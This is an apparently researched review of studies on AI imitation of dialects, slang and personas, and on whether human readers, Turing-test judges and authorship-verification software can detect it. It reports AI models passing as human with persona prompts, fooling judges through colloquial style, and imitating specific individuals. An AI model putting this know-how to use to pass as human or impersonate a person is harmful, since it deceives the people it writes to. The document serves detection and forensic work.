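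The models' use of AAE features also clustered by conversation. GPT-4.1 mini used them in 39 of the 100 conversations, but in a handful of conversations a model used them in nearly all of its 50 attempts. The sentence counts assume that sentences are independent, and this clustering violates that assumption, so a long text from one conversation may contain much less evidence than the same number of sentences from many conversations.

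Chatbots much newer than GPT-4o-mini show the same reluctance when nobody asks for dialect. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five chatbots, including GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on requests that the researchers had written both in standard English and in other varieties. The researchers scored how far each chatbot adapted to the user. A score of 0 means that the replies were equally standard whichever version the user sent, and 1 means that they differed as much as the requests did. For AAE, no chatbot scored above 0.009. For Nigerian Pidgin, scores ranged from 0.12 for GPT-5.3-chat to 0.50 for the Chinese model Kimi-K2.5, so these systems don't suppress every non-standard variety equally.

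An impostor would ask the model for the dialect, and models write much more of it when asked. Kou and colleagues named the user's variety and told three open models with seven or eight billion parameters to reply in it. The models produced AAE features at 41% to 59% of the rate in genuine tweets, compared with about 1% by default. For Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, they reached 25% to 39%. Giving one of these models a persona from the African American community barely changed how far it adapted to AAE. This fits the suspicion that Dunlap and McCoy's interview prompt elicited less dialect from models than they could write.

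The researchers averaged these percentages over several features and capped each feature at 100%, so a model that used *ain't* four times too often would get full marks for that feature. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a model was half as dialectal as people. The researchers also left out the null copula, because their detector reported it in up to half of the replies to standard-English requests. The test shows that the models can produce a good deal of AAE grammar on request, but not whether they combine the features as a speaker would.

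Part of the cause is the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. Before that training, one of the open models adapted noticeably to genuine AAE tweets, scoring 0.15, but only when the researchers presented the tweets in certain ways. After it, no model they tested scored above 0.017. Both research teams cite evidence that reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during training, give AAE lower scores. De Timmerman and colleagues also cite work showing that the AAE in training data is often performative and that everyday conversation is scarce. A model that learned the dialect from song lyrics and jokes might well handle *ain't* better than the ordinary uses of habitual *be*.

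### Other varieties of English

For national varieties of English, the more common problem seems to be that models mix them. For *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) worked with native linguists to build parallel conversations in nine varieties, including Australian, Canadian, Indian, Nigerian and Philippine English. When converting American text, models tended to keep American grammar even when told not to. They also used words and spellings from the wrong country. They changed *eggplant* to *aubergine* for Australians, who say *eggplant*, and wrote *organise* for Canadians, who according to the researchers write *organize*. They often gave Philippine English British spellings, although it follows American ones.

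A word from the wrong dialect may be more useful evidence than a missing dialect feature, because an Australian has little reason to write *aubergine*. But the reader needs to know the variety well to notice it, and a migrant or someone with British parents may naturally mix varieties.

The models also had trouble recognising the varieties, which would make it hard for them to catch such mistakes. Oh and colleagues asked 17 models which of the nine varieties a conversation was in. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best, was right about 70% of the time. It identified Canadian English correctly in 33% of cases and called it American in another 31%. Some of this confusion is understandable because a short conversation can fit several varieties, but the errors still leaned towards British and American English when the researchers allowed for this. The test conversations were machine-made, following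 rules that the linguists had checked, so accuracy on people's own writing may differ.

The linguists also doubted the reference works that researchers use. The usual source is eWAVE, a database of grammatical features in 77 varieties of English. The linguists' ratings of how common each feature is agreed with eWAVE's only 34% of the time. One earlier system based on eWAVE had given an Irish user the pronoun *thou*, which Irish annotators called archaic. An investigator who checks a suspicious message against a published list of dialect features could similarly reject a real speaker whose usage doesn't match the list.

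Adding more listed features doesn't necessarily make a model sound more local. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English. They trained some versions with a reward based largely on how many dialect features the text seemed to contain. The training method that optimised this reward most aggressively didn't produce the text that human judges found most dialectal, and a separate analysis found the fewest recognisable dialect markers in its output. Only two people judged each variety, and they read output from just one of the three model families, but the result is a reason not to equate a high feature score with a convincing imitation. Whether Black Americans accept a model's AAE also depends on more than its feature rates.

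### Slang and abbreviations

An impostor can copy slang more easily than grammar, because a single word may be enough. Wu and Sun compared 58,197 slang usages generated by GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B with 9,115 entries that people had contributed to the Online Slang Dictionary. The human entries were fairly evenly divided between new words and old words with new meanings, like the *toast* in Deb's message, while both models strongly favoured new words. GPT-4o's new words averaged 2.6 meaningful parts when it could choose its own meanings, compared with 2.0 for people's and 1.7 for Llama's.

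The subject matter also differed, with sex, money and swear words common in the dictionary definitions and energy, laughter, surprise and excitement common in GPT-4o's. Wu and Sun suspect that training against offensive output pushes models towards pleasant but vague ideas. When given four choices, GPT-4o picked the right definition for 99% of the dictionary's entries, so there is a gap between understanding and producing slang, much like the one for AAE.

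Their experiment is weaker evidence about impersonation than it might seem. They asked the models to invent slang, whereas somebody pretending to be Deb only has to reuse *toast* and *spot me*. A slang dictionary also tends to collect memorable and rude expressions, and it doesn't show how often people use them in messages.

*When Detection Fails* (2025) compared slang counts in AI-written and human social media posts. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini used less internet slang than people, while Llama models used more. Llama-3-8B used *ppl* and *omg* far more than people did, whereas people favored *lol* and *u*. This matches the missing *u* in Dunlap and McCoy's tweets, although such preferences may not last, because a model's slang becomes dated as its training data does.

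Swearing was the clearest sign of a human writer in that study, since the models had learned mostly to avoid it. But only about 3.5% of the human texts contained any. Even if the models never swore, a post without swearing would give a likelihood ratio of 1/0.965, or about 1.04, in favour of a machine. Like AAE grammar, swearing is useful evidence when it appears, but most genuine posts don't contain it.

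### Life stories and outsiders' imitations

The life story a model invents for its speaker can also expose it. Dunlap and McCoy read ten AI-written interviews from each model and repeatedly found the same story. The speaker grew up poor on the wrong side of town, often with a hard-working mother and an absent father, and escaped through basketball or the army. Whole phrases recurred across interviews. The tone was still upbeat, especially in GPT's interviews, whose sentences averaged 0.26 on a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), compared with 0.135 for the human speakers. In some interviews, the speaker also expressed pride in Black history or described mentoring young people.

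Nobody could expose a single impostor with these themes, because many real people have lived some version of that story. Dunlap and McCoy also didn't count how often the themes came up in the human interviews. The repetition would be more revealing to someone who could compare many accounts, such as a forum moderator who sees twenty supposed strangers tell the story in similar words.

Models may produce such portraits because they learn about a group partly from people outside it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested this with 3,200 participants and 16 identities, including Black women, young adults and people with impaired vision. Members of each group answered questions such as what life is like for them in the United States. Other participants answered the same questions while imagining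 that they belonged to the group. The researchers then had four models answer as members of each group and measured whether the models' answers were closer to those of actual members or those of the participants imagining they belonged.

On the question about life in the United States, answers given as a White person were closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people, but Black personas showed no such consistent pattern. The researchers suggest that White Americans seldom mention their own race, so much of the text that does mention it comes from others, and that other people often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. One model's answer about immigration, given as a person with impaired vision, began by explaining that it couldn't see the border, a detail with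 little relevance to such a person's views on immigration.

The researchers measured what the answers said and how similarly they were worded. These measurements don't show that a model's AAE resembles an outsider's attempt at the dialect, and the inconsistent results for Black personas are a reason not to assume it does. The model's answers were often closer to those of actual Black men when the researchers gave it a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man".

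The four models date from 2023 and include GPT-4 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested five newer open models but didn't compare them with outsiders' imitations. The models' self-descriptions as non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people were more alike than those for other groups and contained more words that set the group apart. Stereotyping decreased when the prompt gave a name or presented the identity as answers in an interview. Larger models didn't necessarily do better, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

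They also found that, although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts written as Hispanic people were mainly in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial or ethnic group. One profile mixed "Coffee, libros, y buena vibra" with English phrases. The researchers see this switching as stereotyping Hispanic people as permanent foreigners. But many bilingual people also write profiles like that, and without knowing how often they do, a reader can't tell whether the Spanish makes a profile more or less likely to be AI-written.

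## Tests with human readers: community members, strangers and practised editors

Feature counts show that AI-written dialect differs from dialect written by people, but an impersonation can still succeed if readers miss the difference. People who know the dialect from their own lives seem best placed to notice it.

### Black Americans' ratings of AI-written AAE

For *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues collected 8,654 ratings from 228 Black Americans who were familiar with AAE. Raters saw the real beginning of an interview answer or a tweet, followed by a highlighted continuation. The continuation was either the person's own words or text generated by GPT-4o-mini or one of two open models, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral. The researchers asked the models to write in AAE and gave them two to five genuine examples. Without examples, the models tended to refuse, fail to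 follow the instructions or go off topic.

The raters didn't know who had written each continuation. They scored their agreement with six statements about it, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average scores for four of them. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the genuine text.

| Statement | Kind of text | Genuine | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
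|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains AAE features | interviews | 0.18 | 1.18* | 0.86* | 0.72 |
| Contains AAE features | tweets | −0.57 | 0.99* | 0.57* | 0.66* |
| Sounds like something a Black American would say | interviews | 0.39 | 1.01* | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Sounds like something a Black American would say | tweets | −0.30 | 0.79* | 0.22 | 0.37* |
| Sounds like someone mocking AAE | interviews | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.74 |
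| Sounds like someone mocking AAE | tweets | −0.79 | −0.57 | 0.14* | −0.20 |
| Would offend me if a chatbot said it | interviews | −0.78 | −0.86 | −0.53 | −0.86 |
| Would offend me if a chatbot said it | tweets | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.07* | −0.55 |

Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' AAE was about as authentic as the transcribed speech. If anything, the raters found more AAE in the AI-written text. All three models scored higher than the genuine text on the first two statements, although some of the differences were not significant. On average, the raters disagreed that the genuine tweets contained AAE or sounded like a Black American. Anyone who used these impressions to identify the real tweets would have tended to pick the AI-written ones.

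A speaker can sound like a Black American without using AAE, though. For comparison, the researchers included genuine radio interviews in standard English, which averaged 0.15 on the second statement, not significantly different from the genuine AAE interviews or tweets. The raters evidently know that Black Americans speak in many ways. None of the six statements was about whether a machine had written the text, so the scores don't show how many imitations the raters would have caught if they had been looking for them.

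Some passages were also much worse than average. Mixtral continued one interview with "real hard fo' me tuh concentrate, ya feel me?", and a rater strongly agreed that the passage sounded like mockery. Llama's tweets were the only set that raters found slightly mocking on average.

The comparison probably favoured the models in other ways. The genuine interview continuations were transcripts of speech, with marks for things like laughter that may have looked odd on the page. The models had to write at most 125 words, continuing text that a real person had begun. Sandoval and colleagues also cite research showing that some of the AAE on social media comes from non-Black people who imitate or mock it, so some of the "genuine" tweets may have been imitations.

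### Why raters can accept what the counts reject

These ratings seem to contradict the corpus counts, in which models underused most AAE grammar. The prompts explain part of the difference, because Sandoval and colleagues asked for AAE and supplied examples, which Dunlap and McCoy didn't do for their interviews. Raters could also count anything they considered a feature of AAE, including respellings such as *fo'* and phrases such as *ya feel me*, whereas the corpus counts covered only grammar.

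The raters also saw too little text to judge how often a writer uses a feature. At the average human rate in Dunlap and McCoy's interviews, a ten-sentence passage has about a 40% chance of containing negative concord and a 3% chance of containing habitual *be*. A genuine passage may therefore show little AAE, while a model told to write AAE may put some into every passage. The model can satisfy readers one passage at a time even if its overall rates don't match any real speaker's.

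### Chatbots that use the reader's own variety

People who know they are dealing with a machine may not want it to use their dialect. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) tested this with 498 AAE speakers and 487 speakers of queer slang, which LGBTQ+ people in the United States use among themselves. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A simulated AI assistant suggested answers, in standard English for one video and in the participant's own variety for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

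AAE speakers and speakers of queer slang both relied more on the assistant that used standard English than on the one that talked like them, contrary to the researchers' prediction. AAE speakers also trusted the standard English assistant more, preferred it and found it less frustrating. Speakers of queer slang found it less frustrating too, but they had no clear preference and felt a greater sense of connection with the assistant that used their slang.

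In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) took 100 existing conversations between a user and someone in a role such as doctor, teacher or shop assistant. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B rewrite that person's lines in light, medium or heavy African American English (AAE). Twelve students who regularly used AAE rated the results. The standard English version scored best on every quality, with especially large leads in trustworthiness and suitability for the role. Heavy AAE generally scored worst, including on whether the language was inoffensive.

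The researchers think respelling was the main problem. In the heavy versions, the models respelled more than three words per turn to show pronunciation, which was the biggest difference from the lighter versions. When the researchers had a synthetic African American voice read the lines aloud, a little AAE improved the ratings for warmth and similarity to the listener, though Standard English in the same voice did best overall. Only eight people rated the speech, but the result suggests that part of what readers disliked was the models' spelling of the dialect.

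These reactions are hard to interpret as evidence about impersonation, because participants in both experiments knew they were judging an AI and may have felt that a machine should not talk like them, however well it did so. Many people would also find heavy dialect odd from a doctor, whether human or AI. In a separate survey by Sandoval and colleagues, 104 Black Americans mostly wanted AI systems to use standard English in formal settings and were more open to AAE in text messages.

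Finch's raters noted that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the researchers had asked them to write like a middle-aged African American woman. This comment is more useful to someone checking a message, because a message in an aunt's name could contain plausible AAE and still sound as if a young man wrote it.

### Cues that mislead strangers

Most people who get a suspicious message from a stranger don't know how its supposed writer talks. They rely on general ideas about what sounds human, which were already unreliable before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) had 4,600 participants read self-descriptions like those on job, dating and holiday-rental sites. Some came from real profiles and the rest from language models trained for the study. In the three main experiments, participants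 were right 50% to 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Neither paying them for correct answers nor telling them after each answer whether they were right helped much.

The participants agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by chance, but they shared some mistaken ideas. They took first-person pronouns, contractions and talk about family as signs of a human writer, although the pronouns and family topics were about equally common in human and machine texts. They were also more likely to suspect a machine when they saw grammatical errors, long words or unusual word pairs, all of which were more typical of the human texts.

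Participants noticed some real signs of writing by the AI models of the day, such as nonsense and repetition. Other people had marked the profiles for these two faults without considering who wrote them. A rule that treated any marked profile as AI-written would have been right 58.8% of the time. Participants would have done better if they had ignored most of their other ideas about human writing.

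Those ideas also made their judgments predictable. The researchers trained programs to predict which texts people would consider human, and used the programs to select AI-written profiles. In new experiments, participants judged 65.7% of these selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by people. The percentages are out of date because today's models rarely write nonsense, but participants in later experiments also mistook a personal tone for proof of a human author.

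In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people a Reddit post with two comment threads side by side, one genuine and the other written by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B. The researchers had told the models only to behave like Reddit users. Participants picked out the genuine thread 66% of the time against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama. Accuracy didn't clearly rise with thread length. It was highest for threads of eight comments and fell at sixteen, perhaps because readers got tired.

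The researchers then looked at the cues named by the 58 participants who were right at least 80% of the time. About half mentioned tone, particularly a lack of sarcasm and humour in the AI threads, and about a fifth mentioned formality. These cues match what other researchers have measured, but there is little reason to think that the 58 were unusually skilled. Each participant judged only about six pairs, so if everyone had the average 61% chance of being right on each pair, about 50 of the 203 would reach 80% by luck.

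### Turing tests with and without a persona

Someone in a conversation can ask questions, which a reader of a profile or thread cannot do. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges message a person and an AI at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes and then decide which was the person. The judges were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online participants. They also took turns as the person being judged.

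One version of the prompt told the AI to convince the judge that it was human and gave it some background, such as the university's psychology courses. The persona version also told it to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the conversations to test language models as judges, describes this character as a chill, nerdy college student. The table shows how often the judge took the AI for the human. A figure near 50% means judges couldn't tell the two apart, and a higher one means they picked the AI more often than the real person.

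| AI witness | Students | Online participants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |
| ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot | 18% | 27% | 23% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. It changed the character's interests and manner as well as its slang, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from wording alone. But wording did matter to the judges, who gave linguistic style as a reason in 27% of games, more often than anything else, citing typing errors, for example, or "more 'humanly' language".

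Most judges spent their five minutes on small talk (61% of games) or on opinions, feelings and experiences (50%). Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, probably because models are trained on so much writing about them. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or tried to override the AI's instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Judges also tended to be right when they paid attention to how a witness handled questions, or noticed that a witness lacked knowledge an AI should have.

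The students did better than the online participants against every AI. According to *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's news release about the study, this may be because the students could ask each other about campus life. That can't be the whole explanation, since they were more accurate with nearly every type of question, including those unrelated to campus. They still judged GPT-4.5 with its persona, rather than their fellow student, to be the human in more than two thirds of games.

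### Colloquial Finnish as a false sign of a person

All of these judges worked in English, for which models have the most training data. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, partly because everyday Finnish differs considerably from the formal language that dominates published text. In May 2026, 36 people took part in a Finnish test against GPT-5.2. Each typed at least three questions and compared another participant's answer to each question with the model's. At the end, 17 chose the person, 16 chose the model and three were undecided. With so few judges, the test could easily have missed a moderate ability to tell the two apart.

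The judges gave 178 verdicts on individual answers and based 58 of them mainly on language. Those 58 were wrong more often than right. Sixteen judges mentioned colloquial Finnish, in 23 verdicts, and always as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and unsure six times. One judge asked each respondent what advice they would give their ten-year-old self. One answer recommended starting exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The other recommended worrying less about what people think, left out a comma and used *mee*, a spoken form of the verb "go". The judge chose the second as the human's because of its style, but the model had written it.

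This is partly because the model had instructions to write casually, while the people had only minimal instructions. Some of them may also have written more carefully than usual because they were in a university study. The model's prompt specified the length of the human answer, which removed length as a possible clue. Colloquial Finnish might be a weaker sign of a machine in a private chat, where people write less formally, but it would still be poor evidence of a person.

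GPT-5.2 also came up with the casual style. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it and had it write the prompt, which called for everyday expressions, small hesitations and incomplete sentences. Bergen had suggested in the UC San Diego release that models can appear human but may not be able to work out how to do so. GPT-5.2 seems to have worked it out well enough to fool about half the judges, so an impostor may no longer need skill in designing a persona.

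The result reverses what earlier rounds of the Imitation Game found with human impostors. Judges in those rounds were most accurate when they relied on language, because outsiders failed to sound like locals. Finns could spot even some of the Finnish-raised children of Somali immigrants. Judges who apply that experience to language models will rely on the wrong cue. Judges in the Finnish test did better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, or tested the known limits of AI systems, although neither approach was very reliable.

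Segersven had earlier run a similar test with rock climbers. He and Henttonen report that the model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. As in the Finnish test, slang didn't expose the model. Its difficulty with fear and training is harder to reconcile with Jones and Bergen's finding that questions about human experiences were among the least useful. Climbers may know what a convincing answer about fear on a rock face sounds like, whereas anyone can produce a passable answer about falling in love.

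### People who use AI writing tools every day

The most accurate human readers so far are people who work with AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read articles of under 1,000 words and judge whether a person or an AI wrote each one. The human articles came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each human article, the researchers had a model write another with the same title and subtitle and about the same length.

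Four readers who rarely or never used AI for writing recognised 57% of the AI articles, but also flagged about half of the human ones. They still rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 on average. Five others, who often used AI to edit or write, recognised 93% of the AI articles and flagged about 3% of the human ones. The researchers had found the first of these five by chance in a small trial. They then recruited four more people with a similar background, who also did well, so the result doesn't depend on selecting high scorers after the test.

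The five experts went on to read 300 articles in all, half of them by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1-pro. They received no training and never learned which answers were right. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article, which o1-pro had written. Of the programs the researchers tested, only the commercial detector Pangram did as well. The vote remained accurate even when the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the clues the experts had listed, although the experts became less confident.

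The experts most often mentioned vocabulary, in 53% of their explanations, followed by sentence structure, in 36%. They knew which words models overuse, such as *testament* and *crucial*, while the non-experts suspected any fancy word. The experts also noticed lists of exactly three items, quotations that all sounded alike, and a lack of surprises. One reader recognised names that models overuse. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles. The non-experts wrongly expected people to write more grammatically than machines, whereas the experts knew that people make more mistakes.

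A single expert is much less dependable than the vote. One wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles as AI-written in the batch that included Claude's. Another recognised 93% or more of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles and all of Claude's, but only 17% of o1-pro's, and none of those written to avoid the experts' clues. The contractions, slang and words like *just* and *actually* in o1-pro's articles convinced this reader that a person had written them. Despite having spent a lot of time with AI text, this reader made the same mistake as the Finnish judges did with *mee*.

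That failure is the best available hint about whether the skill would carry over to text messages or dialect. Russell and colleagues used only professionally edited American English and make no claims about social media. Several of the experts' cues would be useless in the message from "aunt Deb", which has no quotations or conclusion and is too short for a favourite word to recur. Informality misled one of the experts, and a message from a relative is informal throughout. The experts also judged only whether a machine had written each article, and had no particular author's habits to compare it with.

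### Reading once and asking questions

The accuracy figures don't show the expected advantage for judges who can ask questions over those who can only read. Guessing would give 50% in every row of the table.

| Judges | What they judged | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues' participants | one profile at a time | models from before ChatGPT | 50–52% |
| Bouleimen and colleagues' participants | two threads side by side | Llama 3 / GPT-4o | 56% / 66% |
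| Russell and colleagues' non-experts | one article at a time | GPT-4o | about 52% |
| Russell and colleagues' experts, individually | one article at a time | GPT-4o | about 95% |
| Jones and Bergen's judges | live chat, no persona | GPT-4.5 | 64% |
| Jones and Bergen's judges | live chat, with persona | GPT-4.5 | 27% |
| Segersven and Henttonen's judges | three or more questions | GPT-5.2 | 47%, with 8% undecided |

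The experiments differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of questioning. The models in the live tests were generally newer than the models that wrote articles, and some had instructions to play a character, which the article-writing models mostly didn't. None of these studies gave readers transcripts of a conversation and compared their accuracy with that of the people who asked the questions, using the same models and prompts. Still, the figures suggest that familiarity with AI text made more difference to readers than a five-minute conversation made to ordinary judges.

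More time may help judges a little. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges were more accurate against Llama when the conversation lasted longer, but length had no significant effect across all the models. The researchers later ran 396 games of 15 minutes, with nearly three times as many messages, using Llama and the newer GPT-5. UC San Diego reports that models could pass as human in these games too.

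None of these judges knew the person they were supposed to be talking to. Sam can ask the sender about things that only Deb would know, and he also knows how she writes. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested how much knowing someone's writing helps to identify them, using ten groups of three people who knew each other well. One person questioned the other two in a text chat of up to ten minutes. One of the two, the "target", wrote naturally, and the other pretended to be the target. The chat had to be about an imaginary emergency, such as a baby elephant on the roof of a skyscraper. The rules barred personal questions because a shared memory would have identified the target at once.

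The questioners identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%, which is consistent with guessing. They most often judged by word choice, spelling habits and how sociable or organised the writer seemed. Those who were wrong still gave themselves a 72% chance of being right on average. Closeness didn't reliably help, perhaps because it also helps the impostor. The questioner was wrong every time in the closest group but always right in the two next closest.

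Wellyanto and colleagues built an AI impostor of one of the authors. They prompted Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with his life story, a personality test, a description of his writing style and relevant extracts from an archive of 434,085 messages, about 39% of which he had sent. Most impostors could get far less material. His friends and colleagues chose him over the AI in 13 of 20 rounds. When the AI competed against a friend who was pretending to be him, they chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The first is compatible with a true success rate from about 43% to 82%, so the AI may have been nearly indistinguishable from him or fairly easy to catch.

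Another experiment suggests that knowing the person does help readers detect imitations. In the Individual Turing Test, summarised by Wellyanto and colleagues, people ranked possible replies by how likely a particular volunteer was to have written them. The imitations were based on ten years of the volunteer's private messages. They were far more convincing to strangers than to the volunteer's acquaintances, who could usually tell that something was wrong.

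## Authorship verification tests on AI imitations of individuals

Acquaintances can compare a suspicious message with years of memories, but an examiner who has never met Deb has only the message, texts she is known to have written and, for most methods, other people's writing for comparison. Researchers developed authorship verification software to use this material to tell one human writer from another. Several teams have now tested whether it can also tell a person from a language model imitating them.

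### Masking the topic and tracing shared sequences

Many verification methods begin by hiding the topic, because two messages about a broken car will share words even if different people wrote them. A masking program keeps function words and punctuation and replaces most other words with labels for their parts of speech. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) gives the example of "the cow jumped over the moon", which becomes "the N V over the N", where N is a noun and V a verb.

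Masking removes slang along with the topic. It can also remove dialect, since *needs fixed* and *needs fixing* would probably both turn into a pair of verb labels. Even so, Nini and colleagues found that masking improved the accuracy of a method called LambdaG on all twelve collections of texts they tested, which ranged from emails to film reviews. The gains were between 0.5 and 8 percentage points.

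N-gram tracing, the simplest of the methods, looks for short sequences that occur in both the known and the questioned texts. Zeng and Nini used sequences of nine characters, including spaces. The program lists the different sequences in each set of texts and calculates the Simpson coefficient, which is the number of shared sequences divided by the length of the shorter list. In an unmasked example, *at the moment* contains five nine-character sequences and *at the mo im* contains four. They share only "at the mo", so the coefficient is 1/4. Nine characters often span two or three words, so a high score suggests that the texts share habitual phrases as well as individual words.

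### LambdaG

LambdaG measures how much better the known author's grammar predicts the questioned text than other people's grammar does. The program masks all the texts and splits them into sentences. It then builds a grammar model from the known author's sentences. This small language model estimates the probability of each word, label or punctuation mark from up to nine preceding ones. Smoothing gives some probability to sequences that the author could have used but that aren't in the sample.

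The program then draws the same number of sentences at random from other people's writing and builds a reference model from them. It repeats the draw many times, 100 in Nini and colleagues' main tests, so that the result doesn't depend on one random selection. Finally, it goes through the questioned text and adds up how strongly each item favours the known author:

λ = Σₖ (1/r) Σⱼ log [ P(tₖ | preceding items; A) / P(tₖ | preceding items; Rⱼ) ]

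Here tₖ is the item at position k, A is the author's model, and Rⱼ is one of the r reference models. The table shows the calculation for "the N V over the N" with two reference models, invented probabilities and base-10 logarithms.

| Item | Author's model | Reference model 1 | Reference model 2 | Average log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *the* | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| N | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
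| V | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| *over* | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 | +0.39 |
| *the* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| N | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The word *over* is three times as probable under the author's model as under the first reference model, and twice as probable as under the second. The base-10 logarithms of 3 and 2 are 0.48 and 0.30, which average 0.39. The other items cancel out, so the whole sentence scores 0.39. Since 10 to the power of 0.39 is about 2.4, the sentence is roughly 2.4 times as probable under the author's grammar as under other people's.

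Because the score is a sum, an examiner can see which items contributed most. Nini and colleagues found that these items often belonged to ordinary sequences that a human impostor would be unlikely to notice, such as *enough to be* followed by an adverb and a verb.

LambdaG's accuracy in the twelve collections ranged from 71% for news articles to 96% for chat logs. The news articles were somewhat longer than the chat logs, so text length alone doesn't explain the difference. The method does worse on writing that leaves authors less freedom, such as academic prose. On restaurant and hotel reviews, with an average of about 140 known and 170 questioned items, it was right 77% of the time. For text messages, Barlow and colleagues got good results mainly when they had at least 200 items of both known and questioned text, several times the length of the message from "aunt Deb".

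### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

A raw LambdaG score exaggerates the strength of the evidence. The method treats every item as independent, but a writer's second use of a phrase adds little new evidence. Barlow and colleagues found many raw scores between 50 and 100. Taken literally as a base-10 logarithm, a score of 50 would mean the text was 10⁵⁰ times more probable if the known author wrote it.

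Examiners therefore calibrate the scores. They run the method on pairs of texts whose authorship they know, and use the results to choose constants *a* and *b* so that *a* + *b* × score gives a realistic log-likelihood ratio. This requires texts similar to those in the case, which can be hard to find.

The exaggeration can also help impostors, because each repetition of a copied habit can raise the raw score again. Barlow and colleagues give the example of Jamie Starbuck's excessive semicolons. LambdaG considers the words before each semicolon, however, so semicolons in places where Debbie didn't use them would have helped him less. To limit the problem, Barlow and colleagues propose multiplying the score by the proportion of items that occur only once in the questioned text, which shrinks the scores of repetitive texts. This correction did at least as well as ordinary calibration in 45%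 of their tests, without the extra texts that calibration needs. But all the tests used genuine writing, so they don't show whether the correction would stop an impostor.

### Style embeddings

LUAR takes a different approach. It is a neural network that converts samples of someone's writing into a style embedding. During training, it processes short passages by many writers, and the training adjusts it until passages by the same person produce similar lists of numbers and passages by different people produce dissimilar ones. To compare a questioned text *a* with known texts *b*, a program calculates the cosine distance between their lists:

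distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If each list had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a distance of 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a distance of 1. Real lists are much longer, and an examiner can't tell from them which habits made two texts similar. LUAR normally works on unmasked text, so slang and spelling can affect the result, as can the topic or anything else that machine-written texts have in common.

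### GPT-4o's imitations of emails, texts and tweets

Zeng and Nini tested these three methods and three others on imitations by GPT-4o. Two of the others, STAR and AdHominem, are neural networks that also compare style embeddings. The third, the ranking-based impostors method, checks whether the questioned text is consistently closer to the known author's writing than to other people's.

GPT-4o imitated employees of the American energy company Enron, people who had donated their text and chat messages to researchers, and British Twitter users. It received samples of each person's writing and rewrote a text by somebody else to match. Every imitation in a collection started from the same text, so differences in content couldn't explain why some imitations scored higher than others.

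The simplest of the four prompting styles was a single-sentence request. Another had GPT-4o write its own detailed instructions first, and a third gave it the role of a specialist mimic with a checklist of features such as punctuation, modal verbs and misspellings. In the most elaborate, GPT-4o drafted several plans and passages and voted on the best.

The methods rejected most of the imitations, and no prompting style had a consistent advantage. AdHominem was the weakest method, with scores so close to zero that they gave little evidence either way. The evidence against the imitations was strongest for tweets and weakest for emails.

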